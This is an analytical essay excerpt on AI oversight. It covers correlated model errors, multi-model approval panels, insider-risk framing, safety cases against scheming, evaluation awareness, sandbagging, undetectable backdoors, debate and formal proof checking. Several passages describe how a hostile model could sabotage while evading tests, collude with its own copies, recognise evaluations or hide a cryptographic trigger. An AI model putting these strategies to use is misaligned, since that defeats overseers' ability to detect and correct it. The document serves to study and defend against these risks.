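Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that more accurate models make more similar mistakes, in a study of 130 models. They compared each model only with models from other developers, and used a measure that adjusts for accurate models agreeing more often because they are right. They tested only multiple-choice tasks and could not establish the cause of the trend.

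More recent work suggests that comparing models in pairs understates how often they all fail together. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All 67 failed on the same 17 of 330 open-ended maths problems (5.2%). A statistical model fitted to the correlations between every pair predicted that all would fail on 2.3%. Chen also proves that, for three or more models, pairwise correlations cannot determine how often all of them fail.

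The format of the questions mattered a great deal. Chen compared 52 models on 130 multiple-choice science questions, and at least one model answered each question correctly. When Chen removed the options from 79 questions in the same benchmark, there were ten that no model answered correctly. With options to choose from, some model out of dozens will probably guess correctly, but most work that people give AI agents does not come with options.

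Seventeen problems is a small number, and errors in the answer key could explain some of them. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found cases in which models agreed on a supposedly wrong answer because the test question was flawed.

Shared errors make voting much less useful. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve models write programs for 224 problems. A majority vote among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, less than half the improvement that would have been possible if the programs had failed independently. When all the programs came from one model, voting achieved less than 30% of the possible improvement. Knight and Leveson's human programmers had also made matching mistakes.

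A majority vote can even be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model answered correctly, but the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

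### Shared errors and shared aims

All these figures describe mistakes rather than hostile acts. Two models might fail the same maths problem because it is hard, yet have quite different aims. Models that make unrelated mistakes could still share a hidden aim because their developers rewarded them for similar things. A scheming model might also choose which mistakes to make.

The error rates show that models from different companies are not independent products. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) calls vendor labels weak evidence of independence, because vendors train on overlapping public text, build on common base models and use the same test suites. Any of these could also give models a common aim. A high error correlation is therefore good reason to doubt that models are independent, but a low one is only weak evidence that they are. Figures like Kim and colleagues' 60% also don't measure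 the share of risk due to a common cause.

*Utility Engineering* (2025) offers more direct evidence about values. It measured models' preferences among many possible outcomes and found that larger models had more similar preferences, even across model families. The paper suggests that overlapping training data may be the cause. A scheming model could misreport its preferences, so this is far from proof that the models' real aims are converging. If they are, the models could be converging on decent values, but they would also be more likely to all go wrong together.

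An aim might also pass from one model to another. In experiments on "subliminal learning", researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats and have it continue sequences of numbers. A "student" model trained on those numbers sometimes says that its favourite animal is a cat. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports that the effect is most consistent when both models derive from the same original model, but can also occur between models with different origins if the training material covers a broad range of subjects.

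It is unclear how general this effect is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes it to LoRA, a method of additional training that adjusts a small set of added numbers instead of the whole model. The original experiments relied partly on OpenAI's training service, whose methods are not public. A liking for cats is also very different from a plan to deceive people. Still, developers often train models on text that other models wrote, so a safety case that assumes the models are independent would have to rule out this effect.

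### Requiring a second model's approval

A company could apply a two-person rule to AI by requiring a second model to approve any important action the first one proposes. A cloud computing system built by He and Yu works in a similar way, with a panel of models in place of a single partner. One agent proposes a change, such as opening a firewall, and attaches the evidence for it. A panel of models from different families, each with a role such as security auditor, votes on the proposal, and some roles have a veto. The panel has read-only access, and a separate program carries out the change only if the signed votes meet the requirements.

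He and Yu tested this on 500 invented scenarios. A single model approved 18.5% of unsafe changes, while the panel approved 0.3%. These figures exclude ambiguous scenarios, where reviewers are presumably most likely to go wrong. The test also concerned models that misjudge a proposal, so it does not show how the panel would perform if several members were trying to get an unsafe change approved. When all the panel members come from one family and there is no better evidence, He and Yu's system treats their failures as potentially fully correlated, which seems the right default for hostility too.

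An outsider might also corrupt the whole panel at once. Every member reads the same proposal and evidence, and He and Yu warn that an attacker could hide instructions in this material telling the models to approve the proposal. The Northern Bank thieves likewise coerced both managers. Using different models may help, since an instruction that fools one might not fool another.

Models also seem to be lenient towards models that resemble them. Goel and colleagues asked nine models to judge the answers of 39 others without showing them the correct answers. Judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after allowing for accuracy. For example, a large model in Alibaba's Qwen family judged a small Qwen model to be right 71% of the time and a Llama model from Meta 67% of the time, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the test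 (51% against 41%). This leniency could arise without any collusion, because a judge that shares a misconception will mark the wrong answer as correct. Such a judge is still a poor second approver, because it cannot detect the mistake.

The partner can also be a rule-based system or a person. deVadoss and Artzt suggest including a simpler rule-based system alongside neural networks, like the space shuttle's backup computer. A fixed rule that forbids deleting the last backup will miss many other dangers, but it will not collude with the model. A human partner's motives are also separate from the model's, though He and Yu point out that someone who reviews dozens of harmless requests an hour is likely to start approving them carelessly.

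### AI models as insiders

Employers also use vetting to keep hostile people out, and some security specialists want to extend it to AI. Paul Martin formerly headed the UK government's centre for protective security, and Sarah Mercer works at the Alan Turing Institute. In *I'm Sorry Dave* (2025), they define an insider as a person who betrays trust by behaving in potentially harmful ways, and argue that the definition works equally well with "entity" in place of "person". They complain that personnel security specialists mostly ignore AI and that AI experts mostly ignore insider risk.

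*Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar case about the US government. AI models now run on classified military networks, and the Pentagon's GenAI.mil service has had more than 1.3 million users. Yet most insider-risk rules refer to "a person" or "personnel", so the programmes that enforce them may not cover a model with the same access as a person. Pistillo and colleagues want agencies to test models under adversarial conditions, monitor them continuously, and define in advance which behaviour would lead them to revoke a model's access.

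Neither paper depends on showing that today's models are malicious. Martin and Mercer think that what looks like deceit may be a by-product of ambiguous instructions and statistical prediction. Pistillo and colleagues acknowledge that models that resort to sabotage and blackmail in artificial tests will not necessarily do so in real use. US definitions of insider risk include accidental harm, so an agency could act without first deciding whether a model intends harm.

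Access limits transfer best to AI models. Software can restrict which files a model reads and which commands it runs, and this protection works even if most models are dishonest, provided the software is sound and people leave the limits in place. Martin and Mercer note that employees tend to accumulate access over time, and warn that a model could persuade a manager that it needs more access to do its job. Limits also make a model less useful, because it can do little of value without access to anything important.

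Separation of duties can be built into the structure of an AI system. A system by He and Yu assigns proposing, approving and executing a change to different programs, just as nuclear companies separate accounting from production. But if the same model both proposes and approves changes, the duties are not really separated.

Records of misconduct could work better for AI than for people. Martin and Mercer suggest that a body such as the UK's AI Security Institute could keep a record of wrongdoing by AI systems. Sabotage by one copy of a model is evidence against every copy, whereas theft by one employee is weak evidence about other staff. A clean record is less informative, because the model may have misbehaved without being caught, and because the record is weak evidence about a new version with different training. Pistillo and colleagues therefore want checks to continue throughout a model's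 use.

### What vetting cannot supply

Background checks have no close equivalent for AI models. An employer can ask the police, former managers and universities about an applicant, and those sources are independent of the applicant and of each other. Martin and Mercer compare a model card, which is a developer's description of its model, to a CV, the country where the model was developed to an applicant's nationality, and its training data to the people an applicant associates with. They accept that none of the usual checks maps directly onto an AI. A customer who reads a model card is relying on information from the company selling the model.

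The threat of punishment is another doubtful substitute. People who fear prison or disgrace may hold back, but Martin and Mercer say it is unclear whether anyone could meaningfully hold an AI accountable. They instead propose deterring outsiders who might plant or manipulate an AI. A model that cared about its goals might want to avoid being shut down or retrained, but that could lead it to hide more carefully instead of behaving well.

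The most important difference is the base rate. Human vetting starts from the experience that few employees are spies or saboteurs, and that those few are mostly scattered among honest colleagues. There is no comparable count of hostile AI models, because nobody has a reliable way of identifying them. Even a low rate would not have the same meaning. Take the earlier example of an organisation with 500 pairs, in which each worker has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being hostile:

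- If they are people who are hostile independently of one another, the expected number of wholly hostile pairs is 0.0005.
- If they are copies of one model, there is a 99.9% chance that none of them is hostile and a 0.1% chance that all 1,000 are. The expected number of wholly hostile pairs is 500 × 0.001, or 0.5.

Both cases have one hostile worker on average, but the expected number of hostile pairs is 1,000 times higher with the copies. Pistillo and colleagues call the insider risk from AI models "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk from people. That reasonably describes the harm one insider could do, but it is misleading about how many insiders an organisation might have at once.

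An organisation that buys a model may also be unable to judge the risk for itself. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) examined a fictional robotics company that wants to use an AI coding agent that might be scheming. They found that such a company would benefit from a safety case for the model itself, which developers do not currently provide to customers. They also want whoever approves the deployment to record any gaps in their understanding of the system and whether those gaps matter. If the company relied on several models checking each other, that record should include the possibility that all of them are hostile.

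## Applying tests, proofs and output checks to AI models

If every copy of a model might be hostile, having the copies check one another achieves little. Developers can instead test the model, try to prove something about it, or check its work without trusting it.

### DeepMind's argument from inability

*Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*, a 2025 Google DeepMind paper by Phuong, Zimmermann and colleagues, presents a safety case that models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the ability to cause severe harm by scheming, even if they were misaligned. It argues that to scheme successfully, a model needs both basic situational awareness, which means understanding its own circumstances well enough to exploit them, and stealth at the level of the top 5% of humans. If so, a developer has to show only that the model lacks one of these abilities.

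Seven models each made 50 attempts at every challenge. In the 11 situational-awareness challenges, the model worked on a simulated computer and had to find and fix an obstacle that nobody had mentioned, such as a setting that cut its answers short. In the five stealth challenges, the model had an official job, a secret goal and an automated monitor to evade. In one, it managed a user's email while trying to make the user miss a meeting and to hide the evidence.

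The safety case holds for a model and its immediate successors if the model passes fewer than nine of the 11 awareness challenges or fewer than four of the five stealth challenges. Phuong and colleagues reported three passes on awareness and two on stealth. The stealth figure counts any challenge that at least one of the models passed. They admit that the thresholds are somewhat arbitrary.

In one of the two stealth tests that the Gemini models passed, volunteers chose between two job applicants. They almost always picked the better one when they had no assistant or a neutral one, but they picked the wrong one 35% to 56% of the time when an assistant was secretly trying to mislead them. The Gemini models misled volunteers slightly more often than human saboteurs did, though the difference could be due to chance.

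An argument from inability doesn't require guessing a model's aims, but it assumes that the model did as well as it could on the tests. Volkswagen's cars ran clean to pass their emissions tests, whereas a scheming model would do badly on purpose to appear safe, which researchers call sandbagging. Evaluators can't tell from the failures alone whether a model is incapable or sandbagging. But sandbagging the right tests takes some awareness, and a weak model would probably do it clumsily, so the argument is more convincing for the models of early 2025 than it would be for today's.

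### What the outside reviewers found

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett et al., 2026) describes a review by six people, including Robin Bloomfield, who co-wrote *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*. They spent about a day a week on it for three months. Each reviewer first read the safety case alone, to avoid groupthink. They then worked out how the model could cause harm, listed defeaters for each step of the argument, weighed the test results, and wrote three "counter-cases" arguing that the conclusion did not follow.

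The reviewers found moderate support for the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro does badly on these tasks, but only weak support for the claim that it lacks the abilities that would matter in real use. Nine of the 11 awareness challenges test whether a model notices that it has to edit a configuration file, so the reviewers count the 11 as about three distinct tests. The challenges also run in a single session, so they would miss awareness that a model builds up from stored notes or earlier conversations.

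The reviewers also doubt that severe harm requires much stealth. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes after deploying faulty code. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. Both were accidents, while DeepMind's argument is about scheming, but they show how much damage one accepted change can do. A hostile model that needs only one such change doesn't have to stay hidden afterwards.

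Their most general objection is that systems capable of severe harm typically need failure probabilities of around 10⁻⁹, and that no known method demonstrates this by testing a black box alone. The arithmetic is discouraging even for an honest model. All the models failed the missed-meeting challenge 50 times out of 50, which rules out a success rate above about 6% with 95% confidence:

1 − 0.05^(1/50) ≈ 0.058

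Ruling out a rate above one in a billion would take about three billion failures in a row on tasks that represent real use. Phuong and colleagues never claimed such a figure. One in a billion is an aviation standard, and nobody has established that it is right for AI. But if a model can sandbag, the number of trials hardly matters, and even a much looser target would be unattainable.

The reviewers judged the safety case by the standard for a deployment decision, although they could not tell whether DeepMind had used it to decide anything or had published it as research. By that standard, the safety case also fails to state the remaining risk. DeepMind listed several defeaters but did not estimate how likely they were or explain why it could accept them.

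### METR's review of Anthropic

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) supports its assessment of misalignment in the company's own models with eight claims. One is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities. Another is that severe misalignment affecting all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, partly because of experience with earlier models. Anthropic thinks its safeguards would be "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if such misalignment did exist.

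METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed an earlier Anthropic report and agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage by Claude Opus 4 was low (METR, 2025). However, it thought the model could be doing a good deal of "instinctual" misaligned reasoning that was not obvious from the evaluations.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reached a similar verdict on newer models but had less confidence in the evidence. Their best guess was that the risk was low as of July 2026, more because of the limits of the models' abilities than because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld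 from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

This agreement is less reassuring than it sounds. If the models are safe mainly because they are not yet capable enough to be dangerous, each improvement weakens the argument, and Anthropic is working hard to improve them. Experience with earlier models is also less reassuring if Anthropic judged those models by the same kinds of tests.

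The review was lightweight and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication but made no redactions. METR had no power to stop Anthropic from using the models, whereas the US nuclear regulator can refuse to approve a company's accounting system.

Cotra (2026, *Evidence about risk should be transparent*) thinks talk of auditing AI companies is premature because there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on alignment benchmarks, but Cotra says it is hard to tell whether training simply taught the models to game the benchmarks.

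### When models recognise the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell when it is being tested. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) reproduces an example from Claude 3.7. The model had read that a high score in biology would prevent its deployment. In its written reasoning, it planned to give some wrong answers, then decided that the situation looked like a test of ethical behaviour. It submitted correct answers.

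Gemini 2.5 Pro, the subject of DeepMind's safety case, was also fairly good at spotting tests. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues showed models a mixture of transcripts from evaluations and from real use. Given one of each, Gemini would rate the evaluation as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. In its 2026 report, Anthropic lists as a limitation that models may recognize evaluations more often than the company believes.

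How much this matters depends on what the model can do with its guess about whether it is being tested. Kovařík and colleagues imagine a coding assistant that must pass 1,000 tests before it does 10,000 real jobs. A hostile assistant that always recognises a test will pass them all and can then sabotage every job.

Now suppose that it can't tell tests from real jobs at all, remembers nothing from one job to the next, and gets caught whenever it sabotages a test. Its only choice is how often to take the risk. If it sabotages each job with probability p, the chance that it passes every test and then sabotages at least one real job is:

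(1 − p)^1,000 × [1 − (1 − p)^10,000]

The number of real jobs it can expect to sabotage is:

(1 − p)^1,000 × 10,000 × p

The second expression has a maximum of only 3.7, when p is about 0.001. Tests that a model cannot recognise would therefore tightly limit the damage from a hostile coding assistant, whatever its strategy. Nuclear inspectors get the same kind of guarantee by choosing containers at random.

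With p at about 0.00024, the first expression gives a 72% chance that the assistant passes and then sabotages at least one job. If a single act of sabotage could be catastrophic, testers would need about 36 tests for every real job to bring that chance down to 1%.

Both figures also no longer hold if the model can identify even a few real jobs with certainty. Some jobs involve things that testers can't easily fake, such as a live connection to a bank. If one real job in 100 has a feature that no test has, a hostile model can behave perfectly on everything else and still sabotage 100 jobs.

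### Whether anyone has shown that models scheme

Some researchers think the evidence for scheming is too weak. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), by Christopher Summerfield and colleagues, compares research on AI scheming to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. The ape researchers became attached to their animals and reported impressive anecdotes, but later analysis of one chimpanzee, Nim, found that he was largely copying his teachers.

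Summerfield and colleagues see the same faults in research on AI scheming: it relies too much on anecdotes, often lacks proper control conditions, has no clear theory of what scheming is, and describes models in terms that assume human motives. If researchers tell a model to pursue a goal at all costs and it deceives somebody, they need to check whether it also does so without that instruction. The Claude 3.7 transcript is also an anecdote. A model trained on many texts about AI tests may write "this seems like a test" without having any plan.

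These are good reasons to doubt confident claims that today's models scheme. But a safety case makes the opposite claim, that a model does not scheme, and weak evidence of scheming is not strong evidence for that. Better controls would help test both claims, but they would not solve the problem of a model that also recognises the controls.

### A back door that outside tests cannot find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, cleverer tests will not eventually expose every hostile model.

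Their method uses digital signatures. Suppose a bank hires a contractor to train a neural network that approves or rejects loans:

1. The contractor trains an honest network and creates a secret signing key with a matching public key.
2. The contractor adds a part to the network that treats the least important digits of an application, such as the pence in the applicant's income, as a signature on the rest. If the signature is valid, the network reverses its decision.
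3. To get a loan approved, the contractor adjusts those digits until they form a valid signature.

The altered network behaves exactly like the unaltered one unless an application contains a valid signature. However cleverly testers choose applications, they can't feasibly find one that triggers the back door without the secret key, because they would have to forge a signature. If each guess had a one in 2¹²⁸ chance of success, a tester who tried a billion applications a second for a century would have about one chance in 10²⁰ of finding the back door.

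Someone who read the network's internal numbers might still notice the part that checks signatures. A second construction by Goldwasser and colleagues avoids this weakness for particular learning methods that begin by generating random features of the data. A contractor who rigs the random numbers can hide a back door even from an inspector who has the finished network and all the training data. As in kleptography, the sabotage is in choices that are supposed to be random. The proof does not cover the usual way of training language models.

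### Why a goal acquired in training is different

The contractor's back door is undetectable because someone designed it around a secret key. A goal that a model picks up by accident in training has no designer, so there is no obvious way for it to have the same protection.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers an attacker who cannot set the network's internal numbers directly and can only supply training examples, labelled according to a secret rule about when the model should misbehave. The paper proves that if ordinary training can learn the rule from those examples, a defender with equally many labelled examples can learn it by running the same training. If the rule is too hard for anyone to learn from examples, training can't put it into the model.

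Kaneko tested this on four language models using lists of 16 numbers, each between 0 and 1,023. Under the easy rule, the model should misbehave if the number in one secret position was at least 512. Under the hard rule, it should multiply all 16 numbers by secret weights, add them up, divide the total by 1,024, and misbehave if the remainder was at least 512. The table shows how often the attacker's model and the defender's reconstruction followed the rule on new lists after training with 10,000 triggers, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

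| Secret rule | Attacker's model | Defender's reconstruction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One position | 86–94% | 85–93% |
| Weighted sum of all 16 | 50–51% | 48–51% |

The models fitted most of their training examples for the hard rule, but only by memorising them. In every set-up, either the attacker's back door did not work or the defender could reconstruct it.

An accidental goal would presumably not be cryptographically hidden either, although Kaneko does not discuss such goals. Even so, the defender needs a representative set of cases in which the model misbehaves, and Kaneko says that access to the model's internal numbers does not by itself provide one. Developers who suspect that a model is waiting for a rare opportunity have no such cases to learn from.

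A capable scheming model might also choose a cryptographic trigger for itself. It could behave well until it reads a document carrying a particular government's digital signature, which testers cannot forge. This is speculative, but the model would need only publicly available tools.

### Removing a back door without finding it

Defenders can sometimes make a back door harmless without finding it. Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues showed this in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2025), using the known pattern that correct answers to some problems follow.

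Take a simple case in which the correct answer f(x) is always some unknown multiple of x, with all arithmetic done on remainders after division by a prime number. A suspect network computes f, and an attacker has sent in an x that triggers its back door. The defender never shows the network x. Instead, the defender picks a random number r, asks the network about x + r and about r, and subtracts:

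f(x + r) − f(r) = f(x)

Each of the two questions is a random number on its own, so the attacker cannot make either one match a trigger. If the network is wrong on 1% of all inputs, the result is wrong at most 2% of the time. Repeating this 15 times with fresh random numbers and taking the most common answer cuts the chance of error to less than one in a billion.

The defender doesn't need access to the network's internals or knowledge of what the attacker wants. But the method depends on the correct answers having a suitable mathematical structure. Legal advice lacks that structure, so a user can't add a random r to a request and then subtract it from the reply.

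### Debate between models

In the 1980s, cryptographers developed interactive proofs, in which someone with little computing power questions a party that has far more and may be lying. In a well-known example, a colour-blind person holds a red ball and a green ball that look the same to them, and a friend claims that the colours differ. The colour-blind person puts both balls behind their back, secretly swaps them or doesn't, then shows them again and asks the friend whether they were swapped. If the balls were the same colour, the friend could only guess, and would have less than a one-in-a-million chance of being right 20 times in a row.

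In debate, a safety method that Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, two powerful parties argue against each other before a judge. Suppose they disagree about the result of a calculation with a million steps, too many for the judge to check. The judge asks both for the intermediate result after step 500,000. If they agree on it, their dispute must be about the second half, and otherwise about the first. After about 20 such questions, they disagree about a single step, which the judge can check, so an honest debater wins.

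Buhl, Pfau, Hilton and Irving built a safety case around this idea in *An Alignment Safety Case Sketch Based on Debate* (2025). They consider a model that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by reporting false results. The company trains the model by having it debate and rewarding whichever side convinces the judge. Their argument needs four things to be true:

- The model has become good at debating. This fails if the model deliberately avoids trying certain moves during training, so that training never gets to reward or punish them.
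- A model that is good at debating is mostly honest. The rules of the debate have to favour the truth, and human judges have to be accurate enough on the small questions that decide it.
- The model does not become much less honest in use. The company therefore has to keep training it after deployment.
- The setting tolerates some errors, so that no single false answer can cause a disaster.

Buhl and colleagues call this a sketch because they regard several of these as open research problems. The second is especially difficult because much human reasoning lacks the definite intermediate results of a million-step calculation. A dishonest debater can offer a long argument with a mistake in it, and an honest opponent may know that the conclusion is wrong but be unable to find the mistake.

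The two debaters may also be copies of one model, which would make collusion a serious worry under a two-person rule. Debate is meant to prevent collusion by making one side's gain the other's loss, but this works only if the training reward controls what the copies do. Two scheming copies that put some later goal ahead of that reward might agree not to expose each other's lies.

The fourth condition limits where the argument applies. If 1% of a model's research results were false, a company might catch the important errors by repeating experiments. The same error rate would be unacceptable in a model that could delete the company's backups.

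### Mathematics that does not depend on its author

In November 2026, first Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the famous P ≠ NP problem that had been open since the late 1970s. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist, described them in a blog post, *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. The theorem concerns two quantities that someone can calculate from a square grid of numbers. For a grid with a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row, they are:

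determinant = ad − bc

permanent = ad + bc

The determinant stays fairly easy to compute on larger grids. A 20-by-20 grid takes a few thousand multiplications. The best known methods for the permanent roughly double the work with each extra row. If VP ≠ VNP, any formula-like procedure that computes the permanent by additions and multiplications must take a number of steps that eventually outgrows every fixed power of the grid's size.

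Both proofs come with versions for Lean, a program that checks mathematics. The author writes every step in a formal language, and a small core of the program, called the kernel, accepts the proof only if each step follows from the previous ones by fixed rules. A clever author might disguise a gap well enough that a human referee misses it, but making a step look plausible doesn't affect the kernel's check.

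Checking a model's proof is the closest match to software independence in elections. To find out whether VP ≠ VNP is true, a reader does not need to know whether Anthropic's model was honest, recognised a test or shared an aim with its copies. If the theorem were false, a sound checker would reject any proof the model or its copies could write. Passing the check is therefore strong evidence, while a behavioural test may provide almost none.

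The reader still has to trust two things, the first of which is the formal statement. In Lean, subtracting 3 from 2 in the natural numbers gives 0, and so does dividing by zero. These conventions are convenient, but someone who forgets them can write a statement that looks deep but is true only because of the convention. A hostile author could do this deliberately. Mathematicians therefore have to read the definitions and the final statement carefully, though these are usually much shorter than the proof.

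The other trusted part is the checker. A Lean file can contain programs that run while the computer processes it, and the kernel might have a bug that a capable model could find. Readers can reduce this risk by exporting the finished proof and running it through a second checker written by different people, much as Wheeler used a second compiler. They should also list the axioms the proof uses, since an author who is free to add axioms can prove anything.

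Checking a model's proof shows only that the theorem is true. A hostile model could still withhold a proof of an inconvenient result by pretending it is too hard. It could also hide a message in its choice among the many valid proofs, as a sabotaged encryption program can in its choice among valid outputs.

### Which tasks allow this

Output checks work when people can say exactly what a correct answer is and checking one takes much less effort or trust than producing it. Sometimes a few random questions are enough. Suppose a model claims to have multiplied two 1,000-by-1,000 grids of numbers, A and B, and to have got C. A user can pick a random column r of zeros and ones and test whether:

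A(Br) = Cr

This check takes about three million multiplications instead of the standard method's billion. A wrong C passes each check at most half the time, so its chance of passing 20 checks is less than one in a million. The model must commit to C before the user picks r, for the same reason that election officials publish their records before anybody rolls the dice.

Most work is less obliging:

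| Task | What people can check without trusting the model | What the check misses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Proving a stated theorem | Every step, by machine | A statement that means something else |
| Writing a program to an exact specification | A machine-checked proof that the program meets it | Whatever the specification omits, such as leaks through timing |
| Designing a protein that binds to a target | Whether it binds, in a laboratory | Side effects that nobody looks for |
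| Advising on company strategy | Individual facts | A slant in what the advice includes |
| Running a company's computers | Its actions, often only afterwards | Harm done before anyone checks |

Designers can sometimes move a task towards the top of the table. For example, they can ask a model for code together with a proof that the code never reads memory it shouldn't, instead of asking it whether some code is secure. A simple program can then reject any code without a valid proof. But the Bluetooth and TLS failures show how much a specification can leave out, and a hostile model would look for such omissions.

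Safety research is one of the harder tasks to bring under these checks. Researchers can repeat an experiment, but whether it was the right one to run is a matter of judgement. Nobody can yet write "this model has no hidden aims" as a formal statement for a proof assistant such as Lean to check.
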